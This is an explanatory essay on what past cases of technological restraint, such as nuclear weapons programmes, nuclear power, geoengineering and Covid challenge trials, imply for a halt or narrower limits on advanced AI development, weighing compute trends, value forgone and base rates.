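# What past technological restraint implies for forgoing advanced AI

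## The question and the ideas it needs

Technological restraint means choosing not to develop or deploy a technology one could pursue, or doing so only within limits. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that no shield would work against certain future technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), and that the only realistic course was to give up the most dangerous ones, which he called relinquishment. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas asked whether Joy's proposal was viable. If governments or companies decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to build, do past cases of restraint give any reason to think they could keep to that decision?

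Some people think the answer is plainly no. The Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes an essay arguing that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, so humanity will build roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. On that view, a country that holds back only lets someone else go first. Maas found enough abandoned projects, including dozens of nuclear weapons programmes, to doubt this, but also warned that AI lacks several features that seem to have made earlier restraint possible. Much of the disagreement depends on those features and on what exactly people gave up in the earlier cases.

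### What counts as restraint

A technology may be absent for different reasons. People forgo it when they could build it but leave it unbuilt indefinitely. They delay it when they choose to build it later than they could. They limit it when they go ahead within some bound, such as a cap on size or a ban on one use. They drop it when it doesn't work or costs more than it could ever return. Only the first three are restraint. People who drop a failed design give nothing up, so such cases are no evidence that anyone can turn down a technology that works.

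Maas reserves the word restraint for indefinitely withholding a technology from development, or at least from deployment, and lists delays separately. Several of those delays involved no decision. The flying shuttle, for example, appeared only in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier. Other cases are hard to classify. In the early 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money into applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Maas counts this as a deliberate abandonment, but if the agency judged that thinking machines were out of reach, it made an ordinary investment decision, and the case has little bearing on restraint.

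The motive for restraint also matters. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects case studies under a stricter test, which requires that an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but declined because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. A company that shelves a profitable product for fear of lawsuits has shown restraint in the ordinary sense but fails this test. Both kinds of case are relevant to AI. A head of government who believes that runaway AI would kill everyone could stop out of self-interest alone. Cases that pass the stricter test matter for developers who do not believe in the danger, or who expect other people to suffer it, and whom outsiders would have to persuade or compel.

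The most sweeping current proposal is a halt to all development of more capable general-purpose AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that believes the present course is likely to lead to human extinction.) They distinguish the halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt on demand. A state could build an Off Switch and never use it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a narrower halt that forbids training new models above a set size but lets people keep using existing ones, which would lower its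 cost considerably.

Narrow restraint limits a particular capability, use or degree of autonomy while the wider technology continues. One example is Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up only systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes in a personal capacity, agrees that safer designs could deliver many of the benefits but expects the losses to be larger than Aguirre hopes. Carlsmith prefers standing rules that apply at every level of development and let developers move to the next level only after they meet stated safety standards.

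### How a frontier model is made and used

Whether any of these limits could work depends on how people make and run the systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, engineers run enormous numbers of examples through the network instead of writing rules for each task, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can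 check. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute is the processing that all this takes. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, would take some 16,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take about two months. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in all, and the largest known data centre now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

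AI progress depends on methods as well as hardware. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these savings as algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate, based on data up to 2023, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. For models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. The two estimates are not quite comparable, since the later one includes post-training, but the gap matters a great deal to anyone who wants to cap compute. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or in two years if it falls sixteenfold.

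Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the leading openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett would therefore prevent dangerous training rather than try to contain a dangerous model that already exists. However, current models can work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and using more compute for those steps makes a model more capable without further training.

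An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser and a memory, so it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an agent that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the agents complete in half of their attempts.

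By December 2026 such systems do a good deal of skilled computer work and have begun to settle famous open questions in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians had verified it with proof-checking software by the next day. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) reports that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Advocates of a halt want most to prevent superintelligence.

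### The argument from precedent

Arguments from past restraint to AI usually have the same shape:

1. In earlier cases, actors who could have gone ahead held back, and certain conditions (call them C) were present.
2. C helped to bring the restraint about, or to keep it in place.
3. Advanced AI has C, or lacks it.
4. So restraint on AI is more likely, or less likely, than it would otherwise seem.

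*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One comparison in that literature is between fissile material and advanced chips. Nuclear controls rely on restricting fissile material, which is physical and hard to obtain. Advanced chips are also physical, and their supply chain runs through a small number of firms, so controlling them might work similarly. But chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone. The nuclear precedent therefore lends some support to controlling who can train a model, but very little to controlling a model after its release.

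The second step is usually the weakest. Hatz passes on two cautions from historians of the period: nobody can rerun events with one condition changed, and the arrival of nuclear weapons happened only once. A condition may have been present without contributing to restraint. AI may also lack a condition that was present in earlier cases of restraint and still prove governable, unless that condition was necessary. Cases where restraint held without a favourable condition are more informative than their number suggests.

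How closely a past technology must resemble AI depends on the claim it is used to support. One clear case of restraint is enough to refute the view that people always build what is profitable, though it doesn't show how likely restraint is for AI. Hatz found that scholars also use nuclear history for purposes that require little resemblance, mainly as a source of warnings. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. A plan for AI that froze one country's lead could fail for the same reason, even if AI has little else in common with nuclear weapons. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, which looks for precedents for protest against AI, however, treats it as unclear whether any relevant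 analogue exists.

Which conditions belong in the place of C? Maas names some that seem to have helped when one actor held back alone: a long road to a working device, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable along the way; a single institution in charge; public aversion. AI has these weakly or not at all. Joint restraint adds the problems of competition and enforcement. Put as questions, the conditions to test are these:

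- How much value would the actors give up, and how soon would they feel the loss?
- Would rivals go on regardless, and could anyone tell?
- Does the technology depend on a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers, or on knowledge and files that spread?
- Is there a recognisable place to stop, or does the technology improve by degrees and earn money throughout?
- Can people separate the dangerous uses and keep the rest?

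The answers may differ for a general halt and for narrower measures. A general halt requires actors to give up more than a ban on one use, a rule that reserves certain decisions for humans, or a numerical limit on training compute or measured capability. A conditional moratorium, which ends once stated conditions are met, may cover as much as a halt, but only temporarily. Measures that require less sacrifice are not necessarily easier to enforce, because the same model may have both forbidden and permitted capabilities.

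### Feasible and desirable

Whether restraint is feasible is a separate question from whether it is wise. Governments might achieve a halt that does harm. Carlsmith worries most that an international halt would concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian regimes. A halt might also be wise but unachievable. Precedent is mainly evidence about feasibility. The two questions overlap in deciding how long a pause should last, because a longer pause is harder to maintain.

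Carlsmith offers a simple way to judge how long to delay superintelligence, assuming that a safe version would end both ordinary death and the other threats to civilisation. During each year of delay, about 0.75% of people die, and Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1%. Another year of waiting is worth it if that year's safety research cuts the risk of losing control of AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. A high risk therefore doesn't justify waiting unless research is reducing it fast enough. Nick Bostrom uses similar reasoning but counts only people now alive, and concludes that a slowdown of a few years is about the longest worth having. Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and would accept at least a few years, possibly many more.

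Timing also affects the value of a pause. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if the society gets bad news about the danger. But a pause can come too early for people to learn much from it. The paper argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people learned a great deal from further scaling and it caused no significant harm.

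*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt lasting decades, because a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. A halt that long is much harder to sustain. If algorithms improved even threefold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by a factor of nearly 60,000 in ten years, and controls on large data centres would no longer cover it. Barnett therefore expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research as well as chips if they wanted more than a few months of restraint.

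## What collections of past cases show, and how far to trust them

Three collections of past cases are most relevant to AI. They differ in their rules for including a case, and their results depend heavily on those rules.

### How researchers chose the cases

Matthijs Maas used the broadest rule for choosing cases. Maas's 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog covers strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt for any reason, and proposes a motive for each. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms in Japan for 250 years. Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the early Soviet long-range missiles. The abandoned projects include Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and OGAS,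 a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas later put the list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more analysis. The list includes ratings, which Maas describes as subjective, of how strong each restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than we would predict from rational self-interest, and often better than people expected at the time. This is a judgement, since Maas doesn't measure how much restraint self-interest would produce.

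AI Impacts, a research group, included far fewer cases because its stricter test counts only restraint motivated by concern about harm to others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, then asked a standard set of questions about the promising ones. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases with billions to trillions of dollars at stake: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, including airships and human genetic engineering.

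The main finding of AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that social norms can outweigh large incentives, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists also seem to have unusual influence while a field is young. For example, after the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. The write-up is, by its own account, "somewhat more confident than my beliefs". The largest uncertainty it reports is whether anyone in these cases could have captured the value at stake, and so whether anyone was really tempted.

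In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison asked whether protest, including open letters and other public advocacy, had ever helped to stop a technology. Harrison looked for cases where protest might have made a difference and where the technology resembled AI in the commercial or geopolitical forces behind it and in its opponents' fears. The six that qualified were geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After a few hours' research on each, Harrison estimated how much protest had raised the chance of restraint. The lowest estimate was 1 to 10 percentage points, for stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990, and the highest was 40 to 70 points, for particular British emissions targets in 2019. Harrison concluded that protesters had sometimes prevailed against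 powerful interests.

An early version of the study measured the effect of protest as 100% minus the chance of restraint without protest. A reader objected that this treats whatever happened as having been certain. If protest raised the chance of a ban from 40% to 60%, its effect was 20 points, but the formula would give 60. Harrison corrected the definition. The ranges are still one person's estimates. Harrison had also taken part in AI protests and chose cases partly because protest seemed to have mattered in them, so the ranges can't be used to estimate how often protest works.

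Restraint looks common if we count cases more loosely. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, points to American rules on new drugs, housing and childcare, and to licensing exams for hairdressers. It says many of these rules do more harm than good, and takes that as proof that governments can obstruct even useful technology. But Americans still build houses and cut hair, so the examples are good evidence that governments can slow an industry, but not that they would forgo one.

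More recent papers have mostly used precedents as models or as proof that something is possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models for an AI pause because they combine legal obligations with inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that rivals have reached hard agreements before, and each relied on terms the parties could check. Checkable terms may well explain why those agreements succeeded, but a list of successes can't establish that unless we also know how many agreements with checkable terms collapsed.

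### Missing records and doubtful labels

People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but weapons that were never built get little mention, if any. Maas argues that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. Some proposals left no public record, and others are so unfamiliar today that nobody realises they were ever options. Later writers may also overlook cases in which a government gave up a project because it was dangerous, by assuming that the project could never have worked and that the government knew it.

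Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it was. A state that publicly renounces a technology but secretly keeps developing it will seem to have shown restraint until the programme is discovered. AI Impacts gives Soviet research on biological weapons as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

Failed projects probably inflate the count more. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which faced high costs as well as safety fears, and Maas accepts that decision-makers sometimes simply thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. The compilers also disagree about particular projects. AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case of resisted temptation, but Harrison excluded the American programme for such explosions because it had lost its geopolitical rationale, its costs were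 rising and it had little commercial promise. Maas attributes the end of Excalibur, a space-based missile defence project, to worries about risk and to treaty commitments, while AI Impacts lists it separately from the cases in which concern for others prevailed.

Even when a refusal is genuine, its causes may be hard to separate. Sweden could make nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally gave up its programme in 1968. By Harrison's account, a small arsenal offered little deterrence and might have drawn the country into a war, the governing party wanted the money for the welfare state, and the public had turned against the bomb. If public opinion was decisive, the case is encouraging for people who campaign against AI. If the bomb was simply not worth having for Sweden, the case has little bearing on a technology that governments badly want.

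Disasters raise a similar problem. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident of 2011, and opponents of deliberate infection cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. AI Impacts could not tell whether these events turned people against the technologies or are just memorable examples for people who already opposed them.

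The number of cases also overstates the amount of evidence. Five of Harrison's six cases appear in some form on AI Impacts' lists, so any agreement between the two partly reflects the cases they share. Within a few years of the Soviet collapse, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory and joined the same treaties. They count as three states on a list, but they are closer to a single event as evidence about why states disarm.

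### The early electric car

Maas includes the electric car among the technologies that local culture delayed. In his account, electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring in them. One reader of the essay found this deeply implausible and blamed batteries, which could not match the combustion engine until recently. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that culture and technology are hard to separate. This reader argued that people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and needed no hand-cranking, and that manufacturers might have invested more in improving them if more buyers had wanted them.

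A year before Maas's essay appeared, the economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) used records of more than 36,000 American car models to estimate why manufacturers chose one kind of engine over another. They found, in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, that the slow spread of electricity grids had a key effect. They report in a Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, that petrol cars made up only 20% of American production in 1900, while electric and steam cars made up the rest. Electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. That weakens the case against batteries, although drivers still needed somewhere to recharge. By the time most homes had a decent electricity supply, the industry had long since committed to petrol.

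Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated a history in which the grids spread 15 or 20 years earlier, and electric cars came out ahead, especially in cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker 2021) gives their simulated market share as 68–79% with grids 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen think the market would most likely have split, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars stronger in the countryside and for touring. So Maas may have been partly right about touring.

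Manufacturers and buyers separately chose alternatives to the electric car. Whether the main reason was culture, batteries or grids, they weren't acting out of fear of what the car might do. Maas sensibly classes the case as a delay, and it shouldn't count as a refusal. It may still interest people who hope to slow AI indirectly. Maas suggests that early funding for rule-based AI may have delayed neural networks by decades, and that governments could cause a similar delay by steering investment in hardware.

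### Lessons from a single technology

Studying one technology in depth avoids some of these problems but brings others. The works that Hatz reviewed all draw on nuclear history, but some cover 1938 to 1945, from the discovery of fission to the first bomb test, while others cover the later treaties and regulations. The choice of period matters because plans for international control failed in the 1940s, whereas the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, was relatively successful. One explanation in the review is that the superpowers first had to become vulnerable to each other. Anyone who cites nuclear governance as a precedent therefore has to say which period AI resembles, and Hatz warns that the best comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

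Scholars also draw different lessons from the same years. According to Hatz, Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to keep fission research secret. Ord took Soviet spying on the American bomb project as a sign that key ideas in AI would leak too. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust.

Terms and models borrowed from past cases can carry assumptions that don't fit AI. "Arms race" suggests competition over a weapon. Scholars in the review tend to accept the term for military uses of AI but reject it for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy. Many also doubt proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies play a much larger part in AI, and governments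 don't share a sense of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz still defends the analogy, partly because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right. But the review excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so it was likely to miss scholars who looked at nuclear history and found nothing to recommend.

### Maas's doubts about AI

Maas does not think the long list of cases makes restraint on AI likely. Long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, ownership by a single institution, and public aversion seem to have helped lone actors hold back. These features look absent or weaker in AI, which makes unilateral restraint less likely. AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible, so coordinated restraint would be difficult. Maas concludes that history does not show how to design a reliable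 policy. Restraint may turn out to be undesirable, and Maas recommends keeping it only as a backup.

This caveat deserves more weight than the length of the list because it concerns AI in particular, but it relies on the same evidence. None of the three compilers systematically compared technologies that had these features with similar ones that lacked them, and some of Harrison's cases are evidence against it. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new GM crops, although powerful companies were keen to sell them and no disaster had occurred. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, when energy was expensive after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The public was strongly averse to both technologies, which may have made up for the missing features. Public aversion is also the feature most likely to have changed since Maas wrote in August 2022, before most people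 had used a chatbot.

### What a base rate can support

A base rate is the share of comparable situations in which something happened. Calculating one for restraint requires counting the tempting technologies that people pursued as well as the ones they gave up, but the three collections cover only those they gave up. If all 160 of Maas's candidates are real cases of restraint, the rate would be 80% if there were 200 opportunities and 0.8% if there were 20,000. Nobody has settled what should count as an opportunity or how many there were.

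Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to count. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 of them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different state, between 71% and 76% ended without a lasting arsenal. Even this range is rough, because it counts a government that briefly considered a bomb the same as one that built several and dismantled them.

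Even a high rate of restraint among individual actors may not be enough. The danger from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power stations, so building fewer helps. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case norms and regulations as effective as those on nuclear power would be inadequate. Suppose ten developers could each build such a system, and each had a 75% chance of holding back. If they decided independently, all ten would hold back only about 6% of the time. A treaty or a shared scare could raise that figure a lot by making their decisions depend on one another, but the 75% alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

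Even without the doubtful entries, the collections contain a fair number of refusals, which should sway someone who thinks restraint is impossible because technology is inevitable. But they can't support a specific estimate of the chance of a halt, such as 10% or 50%. For that, a few well-documented refusals are more useful than a long list. The first thing to examine in each is what the people involved believed they were giving up.

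## The value given up

The three cases that AI Impacts investigated are the best evidence that people sometimes turn down technologies worth a great deal to them. If people turned down only technologies of little value, past restraint would have almost no bearing on advanced AI, which investors expect to be worth trillions of dollars. AI Impacts gives rough estimates, each spanning a factor of ten. It values geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and nuclear power at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. For vaccine trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with Covid, it estimates $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in a single pandemic.

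### Three expensive refusals

Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering, would cost $1–10 billion a year to run, plus up to about $100 billion in side effects such as weaker solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Moving away from fossil fuels fast enough to avoid the same warming would cost far more. Yet most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and environmental groups rally against outdoor experiments. Researchers have tried to run two such experiments since 2010, but neither went ahead. Large countries seem unwilling to start spraying without them.

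This restraint isn't total. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes a start-up, Make Sunsets, that began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. The trillions are also a forecast that depends on how much damage warming does by mid-century. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* describes the damage to human societies so far as marginal. Governments have therefore declined to prepare for a future benefit, which is easier than giving up one their citizens already enjoy.

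Countries have already lost money and lives by limiting nuclear power. AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that under different regulation American nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. Moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. The figures for Germany are less speculative because it actually closed its reactors. According to research by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which AI Impacts cites, closing the first half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In return, Germany avoided nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion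 a year.

The Covid case concerns how quickly vaccines could be tested. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for participants to catch the disease by chance. In a challenge trial they infect the participants, so they get an answer sooner and from fewer people. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports that 38,659 people from 166 countries had volunteered through one campaign group by the time British regulators approved a trial. But AI Impacts notes that nobody carried one out until several vaccines had passed conventional trials. It thinks challenge trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner. Its write-up estimates the money lost at "billions or trillions of dollars", a much wider range than the one in its table.

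### Value to the world and value to the person deciding

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases was that a technology can be worth trillions to the world but very little to anyone who could build it.

Geoengineering could be worth far more to the world than to any one country or company, so no single actor has turned down the full benefit by forgoing it. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year over its existing climate policies. That is between 0.1% and 1% of the estimated benefit to the world, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the global one doesn't subtract existing policies. Most of the benefit would go to other countries, whether or not they had helped to pay. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year and might want to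 remove a threat to their market, but they would gain little after paying for the geoengineering.

The Covid figures need a similar discount. Pfizer and Moderna would probably have sold about as many doses if their vaccines had come out two months earlier, so they had little reason to push for challenge trials. Governments did, since protecting public health is part of their job and they spend heavily on it in other ways.

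Of the three, nuclear power is the most convincing case of a real sacrifice. A power company earns nothing for preventing lung disease, but when a government closes reactors, its own citizens bear both the higher bills and the extra deaths. The sums are much smaller, however. The $16 billion that the United States might save is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. The nuclear case is good evidence that a rich country will give up billions of dollars a year over a danger that many experts think is exaggerated, but there is no comparable evidence that a country would give up trillions.

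Who makes the decision also matters. Drug regulators and ethics boards take the blame if they approve a trial that goes wrong, get little credit if it goes well, and rarely answer for blocking a good one. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain how they could forgo such large benefits. AI companies both decide whether to train a new model and collect the revenue from it. A licensing agency could give the decision to people who don't profit from it, though AI Impacts isn't sure that an AI regulator would face the same incentives as a medical one. It expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which makes AI harder to forgo than either.

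### The argument that valuable technologies always arrive

The essay that the Cosmos Institute disputes comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, try to explain why restraint works for some technologies and not others. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who works at MIRI.)

Barnett and colleagues argue that no single inventor's refusal to develop a technology makes much difference, because new technologies depend on earlier ones and tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the process that now supplies the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for two rival inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.

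Barnett and colleagues also consider what people lose by forgoing a technology. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Human cloning has no obvious substitute, but it would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, so one generation's abstention proves little. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any alternative, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI to offer both, because machines could in principle do any task and a country that refused to use them would soon fall behind.

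Mechanize stands to profit if people believe this, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. The fullest reply, *Technocalvinism*, is by Luke Drago, who also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help workers compete with automation. Drago argues that nobody who truly thought full automation was inevitable would need to recruit for it. This objection is weak because people can try to speed up something they regard as certain, and Barnett and colleagues want automation to come sooner.

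AI Impacts finds that replacing natural gas with nuclear power, unlike replacing coal, would save almost nothing. Cheap gas has therefore greatly reduced what Americans give up by doing without new reactors, which supports the point about substitutes.

But restraint can make a technology look less valuable. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because of stricter safety rules. With fewer reactors under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AEI's *America's AI future rests on nuclear power* contrasts the United States with France and South Korea, which cut costs by building the same designs repeatedly while Americans treated each reactor as a new project. Part of what Americans gave up, then, was the chance to make nuclear power cheap, so its high price today doesn't show that they gave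 up something worthless.

Governments can also create substitutes. Drago points out that they subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost, as it now does. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity will develop the same technologies in the same order whatever it chooses, but a weaker one to the claim about refusal, because nobody had to give up electricity while renewables matured.

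Recent pressure on nuclear policy fits Mechanize's account better. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) reports that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028 and are lobbying for faster nuclear construction. A large reactor supplies at most about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so new reactors can't supply most of that power by 2028. Still, the long-standing reluctance to build reactors is weakening now that rich companies want the electricity.

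### Can the theory predict restraint in advance?

Drago complains that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable, because any technology people adopt must have had decisive advantages, and any they leave alone must have had advantages that were too small or too slow. Drago also notices that Mechanize narrows its claim during the essay. It starts by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, but by the end it says that only those with overwhelming advantages are inevitable.

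A fair test would use predictions that people made before they knew the outcome, and some exist for human cloning. In a 2024 essay, Karpf reviewed issues of the technology magazine WIRED from 1997 to 2002, the years after scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep. President Clinton had stopped federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. WIRED's contributors thought this was futile. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced plans to clone a person, wrote in 1998 that someone else would do it if he didn't. A 2001 cover story predicted a human clone within 12 months. One biotechnology executive called the procedure "too bloody easy" and believed someone had probably done it already.

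None of these predictions came true. Karpf thinks the forecasters wrongly imagined science as the work of lone rebels. Cloning Dolly had taken 277 attempts. A team trying the same with humans would have needed laboratories, years of funding and many colleagues willing to risk their careers by deceiving their universities. Private investors rarely pay for such uncertain research, so when governments withheld money, it had little other funding.

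Barnett and colleagues can reply that WIRED's writers used the wrong theory, and that a slow payoff explains the outcome. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation more than 20 years later, and it depends on whose payoff we consider. The wealthy father in the 2001 story, who wanted his dead son back, would have benefited in about a year, however long a country might wait for an economic advantage. Karpf, however, doesn't think the case for cloning people was ever strong. If few people wanted it, cloning is a poor example of sacrifice, even though it is a good example of a failed prophecy.

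The nuclear weapons example is less favourable to Mechanize than it first appears, because at least 70% of programmes ended without a lasting arsenal, by Maas's count. A small arsenal may have been worth little to a country like Sweden, or a powerful ally's protection may have been an adequate substitute. If so, a weapon that one government finds irresistible may not be worth the trouble to another, and nobody can tell from the technology alone how a given government will see it.

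Covid challenge trials are the hardest of these cases for the theory to explain. The benefit was large and would have arrived within months, and conventional trials were a poor substitute when people were dying every month. On Mechanize's criteria, the refusal to use challenge trials should have collapsed. The theory can explain that refusal only if we add that the people deciding must be able to keep the gain. Restraint should then be hardest where decision-makers can quickly obtain something large for themselves that they can't get any other way. A handful of cases is enough to suggest this tendency, but not to show that it has no exceptions.

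### "Only a delay"

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that humanity can forgo it permanently. No historical record could refute this claim, since any technology still unbuilt might be built later.

For people who want to pause AI, the concession is worth a lot. For about 35 years, from 1978 to 2013, the United States didn't start building any power reactor that it later completed. Nobody has cloned a human in the roughly 30 years since Dolly the sheep. A pause of that length on superintelligence would give most advocates of a halt what they are asking for, and would last far longer than the few years that Bostrom thinks worth having.

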